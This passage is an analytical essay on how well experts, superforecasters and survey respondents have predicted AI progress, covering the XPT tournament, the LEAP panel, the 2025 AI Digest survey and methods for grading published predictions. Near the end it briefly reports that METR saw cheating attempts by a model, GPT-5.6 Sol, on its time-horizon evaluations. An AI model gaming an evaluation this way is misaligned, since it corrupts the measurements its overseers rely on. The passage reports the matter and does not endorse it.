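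The organisers wanted both accurate forecasts and good arguments. They offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and predicted other participants' forecasts well. They asked 59 questions, many about several dates, which is probably why the institute now counts 172.

The work typically took dozens of hours. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for replies from a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". A reader of the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. At those rates, about 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished. If AI specialists dropped out as often as other experts, only about 16 of them finished.

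The same reader suspected that experts who spend dozens of hours debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for high risk. Superforecasters routinely enter tournaments, so taking part reveals less about them. This is a guess, since no one tested the participants' personalities, but a dropout rate above half is reason enough not to treat the remaining experts as typical of their fields.

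### What each group thought about risk

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 20% chance of one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 9%. The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

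Part of that gap comes from different expectations about how capable AI will become. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume that human-level or economically transformative AI would exist by 2070, their estimate of AI extinction risk more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%.

Their answers about advanced AI also varied greatly with the definition. They gave a 50% chance that one specified kind would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI would be able to replace all human labour or would transform the economy to a similar degree.

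Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Some participants blamed the dropouts and slow comment threads, and one thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

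### Four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the outcomes of 38 of the first XPT questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a benchmark of questions about long passages of text) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
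|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 | 0.833 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 | 1.245 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 | 0.772 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 | 1.319 |
| Average probability, or sum of logs | 24.6% | 9.7% | | 4.169 |

The benchmark figures seem to be the chance each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score would be much smaller. If so, the actual MATH and MMLU scores were both just below the superforecasters' 95th percentile. According to Metaculus, Steinhardt had given MMLU a 50% chance of exceeding that percentile.

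The experts did better on all four questions, but every result was still above their median forecast. About half of all results should fall below a well-calibrated group's median. All four would land above it by chance one time in sixteen if the questions were independent, and more often if they were positively correlated.

#### What the experts' lead is worth

The last column of the table gives the difference between the two groups' log scores on each result. These differences add up to 4.17 in the experts' favour. If the questions were independent, the experts' forecasts gave this set of results about 65 times (*e*^4.17) the probability that the superforecasters' did. Someone who had started with equal trust in the two sets of forecasts should then favour the experts' by about 65 to 1.

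But the four questions are not independent. The same few companies built the systems behind these results, and MATH and the Olympiad both test competition mathematics. Under the formula for the effective number of questions, with the invented correlation of 0.6, the four are worth about 1.4. Shrinking the total in proportion gives 4.17 × 1.4/4 = 1.46, a ratio of about 4 to 1. A correlation of 0.3 would give about 9 to 1. This discount is rough, because the formula applies to the margin of error of an average score and nobody has measured the correlation.

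The Olympiad question should probably not count. Forecasters had to predict the year AI would win gold, and a question like that can resolve early only if the event happens early. If AI systems had failed in 2025, the question would still be open and the superforecasters would not yet have received any credit for their doubts. Scoring "when" questions early therefore always favors forecasters who expected the event soon. Without the Olympiad, the undiscounted ratio falls from 65 to 17.

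The three benchmarks have a similar problem, if the table does show chances of a score at least as high as the result. A forecaster certain that every score would be 100% would have given each of these results a probability of 100% and beaten everybody. A proper scoring rule would instead use the probability density at the actual result. Doing that exactly requires the full distributions, but if both groups' forecasts were bell curves of equal width, the experts' lead on the three benchmarks would shrink to about 6 to 1, or about 2 to 1 after discounting for correlation.

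All these ratios are based on group forecasts, so they don't show how often an individual expert beat an individual superforecaster. The experts did better on AI, but the evidence is much weaker than the 65 to 1 ratio suggests.

### A tie on the questions as a whole

The experts' lead disappears when all 38 resolved questions are combined. The other questions were about bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and further indicators of AI progress. Overall, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

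Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That gap is ten times the largest gap between groups within the tournament. Expertise and forecasting practice both seem to improve accuracy, but the tournament may instead have attracted people who try harder.

Individual participants, however, failed to beat either of two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The rules' success is therefore a poor guide to how well they would predict fast-moving AI benchmarks.

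Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the medians beat a forecast of "no change", and none that they beat the trend rule. Combining many people's forecasts seems to improve accuracy far more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

### Did the experts know more about AI?

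On two of the climate questions, the experts were further from the truth than the superforecasters:

| 2024 result | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts' error was a third larger than the superforecasters' on hydrogen and nearly twice as large on carbon capture. In both cases the experts had expected more technical progress than the superforecasters, as they had on AI. One explanation for all six results is that experts expect technology to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was very fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was not.

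The medians above may not come from AI researchers. The institute's overall comparison uses experts forecasting within their own fields, and if these medians do the same, they come from climate specialists. The tournament started with only nine climate specialists, and at the general dropout rate, four or five would have been left. Optimistic hydrogen forecasts from so few climate specialists can't show that AI researchers are optimistic about everything.

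They could still be examples of a narrower habit, in which specialists overrate how fast their own field will advance. People tend to enter a field because they expect it to progress, and they hear about its promising results. If specialists in general have this habit, those in AI would have beaten the superforecasters from 2022 to 2025 without any special insight, because AI happened to be the field that advanced quickly.

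Real knowledge of AI would also explain the experts' lead, though some of that knowledge may have been inside information. One participant skipped MMLU because they had seen an early GPT-4 score, and the experts' lead was larger on MMLU than on the other two benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that inside information helped, since nobody knows whether any other participant had seen the score and made a forecast anyway.

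The tournament's data could separate these explanations better than the published medians do. If the AI specialists also expected cheap hydrogen, general optimism becomes more likely. If they matched the superforecasters on hydrogen and beat the nuclear and biology experts on AI, knowledge of AI becomes more likely. The best test would be a set of AI questions on which progress was slower than expected, like Steinhardt's on robustness, because specialists who know the subject should predict some of those cases.

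LEAP, the institute's later panel, provides some evidence against technical knowledge as the main cause. Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. If knowing how AI systems work led people to expect much faster progress, the computer scientists should have predicted much faster progress than the economists. All of LEAP's experts follow AI to some degree, though, so general familiarity could still matter.

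On what has come out so far, optimism explains the XPT results at least as well as knowledge does.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100, every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so neither side can cite short-run accuracy in the XPT as support for its estimates of long-run risk.

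A weak relationship could have gone undetected. With 169 people, a correlation must be about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant, and with the 110 or so who finished, about 0.19. Errors in measuring either quantity would also push the measured correlation towards zero.

The risk estimates are hard to measure. In a companion survey of the public, asking about extinction in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages lowered the answers by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect tournament participants less, because the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

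A more basic reason to expect little correlation is that the people most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, as Karger and colleagues found. In another comparison from the tournament, covering 45 shorter-run indicators, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely. If the two sides predict much the same thing for 2024, the results for 2024 can't show which is more accurate.

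Even within this one tournament, the answer therefore depends on who stands in for AI safety researchers. Domain experts were clearly better than superforecasters at predicting AI benchmarks, but grouping people by the risk they stated leaves hardly any difference to score.

#### People who predicted others well

One measure did correlate with beliefs about risk. Participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Sceptics about AI risk could cite this as evidence for their view, because there is some reason to think that people who are good at predicting other forecasters also tend to be good at predicting events.

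That reason comes from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting others' forecasts, and others to a proper scoring rule based on what happened. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

The experiment supports reciprocal scoring as an incentive, but it doesn't show that the people with the best reciprocal scores in a tournament are also the best forecasters of events. A rough check using the XPT gives some evidence against that idea. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates, but those who were more accurate about real events did not.

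A more mundane explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Suppose a group's median estimate of extinction risk is 1%, and two participants each guess that everyone shares their own estimate. One who believes 0.1% will be off by 0.9 percentage points, while one who believes 25% will be off by 24. The more worried participant looks much worse at predicting the group's views, even if 25% turns out to be the better estimate of the risk. Karger and colleagues report that strong believers in AI risk in the tournament did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts of it.

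The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI means AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas. The experts' log score on that question alone will be 2.2 higher than the superforecasters' if he does, and less than 0.1 lower if he doesn't.

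### LEAP's first results

LEAP includes many more AI questions than the XPT and repeats some of them, so it can show whether people learn from their mistakes. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each. Superforecasters wrote more than 100 words in 47% of their explanations, compared with 25% for experts.

Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and that where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The experts differed much more among themselves. On questions that let people state their uncertainty, disagreement among experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. One can therefore infer little about a forecast from the fact that an expert made it.

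#### Hard programming problems

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel to predict the top score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

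A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. When the survey opened, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 later solved five. By the reader's count, AI systems as a whole had gone from three problems to five, a much smaller advance than the best single model's jump from 7% to 33%.

The reader has a good point about ability, but LEAP asked about the best score of a single system, and the median expert's forecast of that score was far too low. Luck may have contributed to that score. A system with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty. With five such systems and independent luck, there would be a 22% chance that at least one did so. A forecaster who had noticed how few problems there were should have allowed for a large jump.

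This result can't show which group forecast better, because the institute's account gives no median for superforecasters. It does report that the top quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030, so some superforecasters gave much higher forecasts than the typical expert.

#### Risks from AI in biology

In the institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk, experts and skilled forecasters were asked to forecast AI capabilities, one of which AI already had. The Cybench question in the AI Digest survey had a milder version of this problem because its record was outdated. In such cases, a forecast may be years too late partly because the forecaster doesn't know what AI can already do. That is still bad for anyone relying on the forecast, but better testing and faster publication might fix it, whoever is forecasting.

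#### METR's time horizons

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these medians:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
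| Year in which the 80% horizon first reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This single result raised the record by most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected for the whole year, with more than seven months left. People who answered in the last three days of the survey could have seen this figure, which may have raised the medians slightly.

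If the 80% horizon doubled every seven months, the slower of the two rates reported for METR's 50% horizon, it would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.4 hours. Both median forecasts match the slower trend almost exactly, although there was already evidence for the faster one.

The experts' date for an eight-hour horizon, 2030, is harder to defend. Even on the slow trend, the record would reach eight hours around September 2027. The experts' medians were 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030, which would mean the horizon took more than two years to double. The two medians may come from different people, so no single expert necessarily believed both, but together they imply that progress was about to slow sharply. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown.

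Here the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of the XPT. They also expected AGI slightly sooner, which LEAP defined as affordable AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, the median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty, since the middle half of the experts' forecasts ran from 2039 to 2065.

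Over the previous nine months, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts of AI's importance more than the experts had. LEAP participants twice forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap from 0.36 to 0.17.

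## Short against long timelines in the 2025 AI Digest survey

The XPT and LEAP group people by expertise. The AI Digest survey also asked people when they expected advanced AI and how badly it might turn out, so researchers can use the data to group them by their views on AI. Epoch AI compared the accuracy of people with shorter and longer timelines and found almost no difference.

AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, opened the survey in late 2024, when people were arguing over whether AI progress had stalled. Its 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers. Binksmith and colleagues report that several well-known AI researchers shared their forecasts, which may have led their followers to take part.

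Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would be extremely bad for humanity. The survey asked about every *cognitive* task, so people who answered 2030 may have expected capable robots much later. Epoch AI's description of human-level AI seems to include physical tasks as well.

### Five benchmark forecasts

| Benchmark | Record when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
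|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% (as respondents saw it) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench.

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many wrongly expected companies to withhold high scores. Some wrote that the tasks looked hard but didn't extend the trend in scores, and Epoch AI couldn't tell how they chose their numbers. The organisers also showed forecasters an outdated record, which probably made the forecasts less accurate. Someone who expected a rise of 27 points would have forecast 62% from the 35% they were shown, but 72% from the true record of 45%, halving the error.

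According to Planned Obsolescence, where the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra writes, Anthropic had set up only 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and its Claude Opus 4.5 model solved 32 of them. Counting the missing task as a failure would make the score 80%, still far above the forecast.

Respondents who expected fast progress on SWE-bench Verified mainly argued that the tasks suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, that companies were tuning their models specifically for this benchmark, and that scores on most benchmarks climb quickly once they start to rise. Epoch AI thinks all three arguments were broadly right, and finds it slightly puzzling that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

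The forecasts may have been too high partly because some respondents reasoned from o3's 71.7%, which the organisers had refused to count. Under the survey's rules, the record was only 62% in December 2024, so these respondents started about ten points too high. The median forecast was also close to the most that any system could plausibly achieve. All the models that Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, and the median respondent expected a single system to solve slightly more than that. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges that *AI 2027* also predicted too high a score on this benchmark.

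Given eight hours per RE-Bench task, the median human expert scored 0.66 and an expert at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. A forecast of 1.1 meant that AI would overtake the median expert within a year and come close to the 90th percentile. People who forecast 1.2 or more tended to argue that companies would train heavily on tasks of this kind, which give quick feedback. Those who forecast less than 0.9 mostly gave no real reason, and one called their number a naive guess.

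The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. The model's overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. Epoch AI also thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. The forecast was good, but probably not as good as its 0.03 error suggests.

Respondents with high forecasts for OSWorld thought the tasks were an engineering problem that more effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought the tasks needed vision, a weakness of language models. But a system can do much of OSWorld without looking at the screen, though few people probably knew this at the time. The result of 72.6% is almost the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored, but the comparison is rough because the benchmark changed during 2025.

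### Forecasts before and after o3

Forecasts were generally higher after OpenAI announced o3, and much higher on FrontierMath. Epoch AI says the early FrontierMath median was about 30% below the result. This must mean percentage points, because a forecast 30% smaller than the result would have been about 28%, and Binksmith and colleagues say o3's 24% had already passed the early median. The later median was about 10% above the result. If that figure is also in percentage points, the two medians were roughly 11% and 51%.

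The overall median of 40% was very accurate because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. If the survey had closed before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been nearly as bad as Hypermind's forecast of MATH for 2022.

Knowing the benchmark well didn't guarantee a better forecast. The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so even 75% seemed possible. He now thinks he relied too much on those difficulty levels and read too much into o3's sudden jump.

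### Accuracy by timelines

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, while those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059. Higher is better, and individual scores on the survey's leaderboard range from about −6 to 2, so the gap of 0.073 is tiny. The medians differ by a similar amount, at +0.023 and +0.088.

The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.39). That *p*-value implies a margin of error of about 0.17, so the group with later timelines could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.09 behind to 0.24 ahead. This margin is too narrow to apply to other years because it accounts for chance in who responded but not in which five benchmark results came up.

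Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result after writing its analysis but doesn't say whether it recalculated the scores by timelines. People with timelines of 2030 or earlier tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so the change probably improves their scores and could shrink or reverse the gap.

Higher forecasts helped on Cybench and OSWorld, where the median forecast was too low, and hurt on SWE-bench Verified. If progress had been a little faster on every benchmark, the short-timelines group would have outscored the long-timelines group with the same forecasts, so the tie partly reflects how fast AI progressed in 2025.

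The two groups also had fairly similar beliefs, since most of the group with longer timelines still expected human-level AI in the 2030s. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, at one point had a median of around 2031, which would put him in that group. The comparison can't show how people who expect human-level AI in 2060 would have done, because hardly any took part.

Respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. The AI Futures Project says this "naively" suggests that the world is on track for 2030. But people who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well, so the same reasoning would also support a later date, such as 2036.

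#### No scores by stated risk

Comparing respondents by the risk they stated would bear more directly on the dispute over AI safety than comparing them by timelines. Binksmith and colleagues planned to do this, and also to compare people with and without experience in AI. Their May 2025 update plots each group's forecasts but gives no accuracy scores, because most of the questions were still open. Epoch AI's later analysis breaks scores down only by timelines. The organisers have the data to score the other groups, but the less worried group would be small, because three-quarters of respondents put the risk above 10%.

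#### Staff of the AI Futures Project

The leaderboard includes a few people whose work is on AI risk, among them three members of the AI Futures Project who chose to share their names:

| Forecaster | Rank among all 413 | Rank among people who answered at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 after o3 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 after o3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 before o3 |

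All three finished in the top tenth. If they were no better than the other entrants and their results were independent, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand. But they are colleagues with similar views, so their results are not independent. Staff who kept their names private may have done worse. The three were also competing mainly against junior volunteers.

They did particularly well on Cybench, where they expected faster progress than most respondents, and on public concern about AI, where they expected a smaller rise. Their worst results came from expecting too much progress, on SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and on RE-Bench for the other two. Lifland kept his entry anonymous because he was in charge of settling the questions and choosing the scoring method.

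Kokotajlo's two ranks show that the entry date mattered. About 5% of the early entrants (7 of 138) beat him, compared with 12% of the later ones (33 of 275). The averages for short and long timelines combine early and late entrants, so they could mislead if people with short timelines tended to answer earlier or later than people with long ones.

### How often the ranges were right

Between 35% and 39% of the people who answered each question added a valid 80% range.

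| Question | Valid ranges | Share containing the result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| AI revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. That is much better than the Hypermind crowd did in 2022, when two of four results fell outside its 90% ranges. However, people who choose to give a range may be more careful than those who don't.

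The median forecast was most accurate for FrontierMath, but that benchmark ranked only fourth for the share of forecasters whose ranges included the result. Many of those whose ranges missed probably answered before o3 was announced, when the record was 2% and a range reaching 30% would have seemed generous. The median for SWE-bench Verified was further off, but most people's ranges included a score in the low eighties.

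Revenue stands out because 42% of the ranges missed the result, instead of about 20%. The result was nearly double the median forecast, so most of the ranges that missed must have been too low. The forecasters who gave them chose a low central estimate and were also too sure that revenue wouldn't be much higher.

### Revenue, public concern and OpenAI's risk levels

The median revenue forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, and Cotra, who came third overall, expected it to triple. It grew about 4.8 times from Epoch AI's corrected figure for the end of 2024.

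Respondents had another reason to guess low. The survey included OpenAI's forecast that it would make $11.6 billion over the whole of 2025. OpenAI was by far the largest of the three companies, so $16 billion for all three would have looked reasonable to anyone who didn't notice that OpenAI's figure was a full-year total.

The sum also mixes two accounting methods. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* explains that when customers buy access through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment and Anthropic counts the whole amount, which raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's. This difference may explain some of the forecast's error, but is unlikely to explain most of it because the error was so large.

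In its review of the survey, Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the results largely support this, with revenue as a possible exception. The exception is large because revenue was the survey's only direct measure of how much people would pay to use AI, and it grew faster than forecast by a group unusually optimistic about AI progress.

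By contrast, respondents overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Their median forecast was 2%, but the actual figure was 0.6%, a difference of 20 people against six in a poll of 1,000. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the issue up the list. They may have assumed that the public would soon share their own concerns, much as the strongest believers in AI risk in the XPT overestimated how worried other participants were.

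The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level in four areas:

| Area | Increase | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

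On the three questions that settled, the median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering 50% to everything. Three questions are too few to say much about skill, but these are the survey's only questions about dangerous abilities, and the respondents, who had forecast benchmarks well, did not do as well on them.

The forecasts on chemical and biological threats were off partly because of how respondents read the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reached "high" if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. Many respondents argued that it would be hard for a model to develop new kinds of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they gave too little weight to the second criterion, which Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 seems to have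 met.

Resolving the question as "yes" took some judgement. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the question as ambiguous because the new framework tracked these threats differently. A forecaster who put the chance at 10% would have scored much worse because of the "yes", whereas an ambiguous resolution would not have hurt their score.

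### No generalists to compare with

The survey shows that a group made up mostly of people worried about AI, many of whom expected human-level AI soon, forecast benchmarks well for a year. It doesn't show whether generalists would have done better or worse, because the organisers didn't recruit a group of them to answer the same questions. Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster according to Epoch AI, came 14th, but one person's result is too little for a comparison.

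The questions also appeared on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, a page run by Romeo Dean, one of the survey's organisers. The median forecast there was 14% for FrontierMath, much less accurate than the survey's median, and $19.7 billion for revenue, which was more accurate. But the page shows only three to five forecasters per question, too few for either number to be evidence about generalists, and some of them may have answered the survey too.

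### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and "uplift" (how much AI adds to what people can do). It closed on 25 January 2026, and forecasts will be scored against figures as of 31 December 2026, so there are no results yet.

The new edition relies less on individual benchmarks. One question is about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 37 benchmarks into one number. This reduces the effect of a faulty or outdated test, but it is still one observation about the pace of progress. A copy of the question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Under the rules there, if Epoch AI changes the index, the organisers use the latest official scores unless their meaning has changed, in which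 case they can adjust the scores or declare the question ambiguous.

Another question concerns how quickly METR's 50% time horizon doubles. A trader on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* explains the method. The organisers take every model that set a record over a 12-month period ending with the latest record-setter, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of their time horizons. The doubling time is

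$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

where *b* is the slope of the line. If METR had stopped publishing after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would have been 3.7 months.

Fitting a line to several models makes the result less dependent on one noisy measurement, but entrants can easily misjudge what they are predicting. An entrant who expected the record to rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours over the year would be predicting about 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. The fitted line could give a different doubling time if most of the rise came early or late. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the time horizon already looked too conservative by early March.

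METR's difficulties with cheating could affect this question too. Its standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly lower than its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.6 Sol would not set a record. If METR had excluded the cheating attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol would have set a record and probably shortened the doubling time considerably.

The organisers also replaced the question on the country's most important problem. The new one, described in Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks in*, uses a YouGov poll to measure the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, minus the share who think the opposite. The previous result was −11 percentage points. The new question should be more informative because the old one's answer depended on a handful of people in each poll.

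The Manifold copies attracted a few dozen traders each, which makes them a more useful comparison than the Metaculus page for 2025. But the traders are not a proper control group of generalists. They reminded one another to fill in the survey before it closed, so they probably overlap with the survey's respondents. Trading also continued after the survey closed, so a fair comparison would have to use prices from 25 January.

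## Grading the published predictions of named people

Surveys collect forecasts in a form that organisers can score. But the best-known people on each side of the argument about AI make many of their predictions in essays, podcasts and social-media posts, usually without specifying how to judge whether they came true. Supporters and critics can then each quote the predictions that suit their view of the person's record.

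An invented example shows how much this can distort a record. Suppose a commentator publishes 20 predictions in January, with a probability for each, and ten come true by December:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 |
| 70% | 8 | 4 |
| 30% | 7 | 3 |

The average Brier score is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. An admirer can accurately quote the three successes at 90% and two of the successes at 70%, which average 0.04, an excellent score. A critic can just as accurately quote the two failures at 90% and three of the failures at 70%, which average 0.62. Even someone who answered 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would have a more than 99% chance of getting at least five successes to quote.

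Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives examples of past predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone. Garfinkel later acknowledged that the post didn't explain how he had found the examples, which affects how representative they are. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists a few years earlier, and they gave him the impression that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. The examples may be fair, but readers can't tell how many better predictions Garfinkel left out.

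### A procedure for fair grading

*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) describes a financial pundit who constantly warns of a recession, refuses to give a date, and takes credit whenever markets fall. According to the post, people who want credit as forecasters must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that everyone agrees on the outcome, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Few people meet all four conditions outside tournaments, so a grader has to make up for what is missing:

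1. Collect every dated prediction the person made in a chosen period, including the obscure ones. If there are too many, draw a random sample.
2. Write down what would count as success before looking up any outcomes.
3. Turn words into ranges of probability. "Probably" might become 55% to 85%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is then somewhere between 0.30 and 0.72, and the grader should publish both ends.
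4. Label claims that are too vague "ungradable", and report how many there were.
5. Remove the names, mix predictions from concerned people and sceptics, and give the list to someone who doesn't know who wrote which.
6. Compare each prediction with a baseline from the same date, such as the trend or the crowd forecast at the time.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own predictions since 2018, and its results show why the criteria need to be set before grading. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. Of the latest ten predictions, two were hits and five were partial hits, so counting partial hits as half raises the rate from 20% to 45%.

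Some of the verdicts are generous. In 2021 the authors predicted that a small model would match the record on an image benchmark with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They counted this as a hit because a Google model with about a fifth of the parameters almost matched the record. The verdicts are also sometimes inconsistent. The authors graded two predictions that had not come true by 2024 differently, calling one "partial" because there was still time and the other a miss because it needed another year.

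The predictions have no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 48% is a good result. It would be impressive if the predicted events were unlikely and poor if they were nearly certain.

### *AI 2027*

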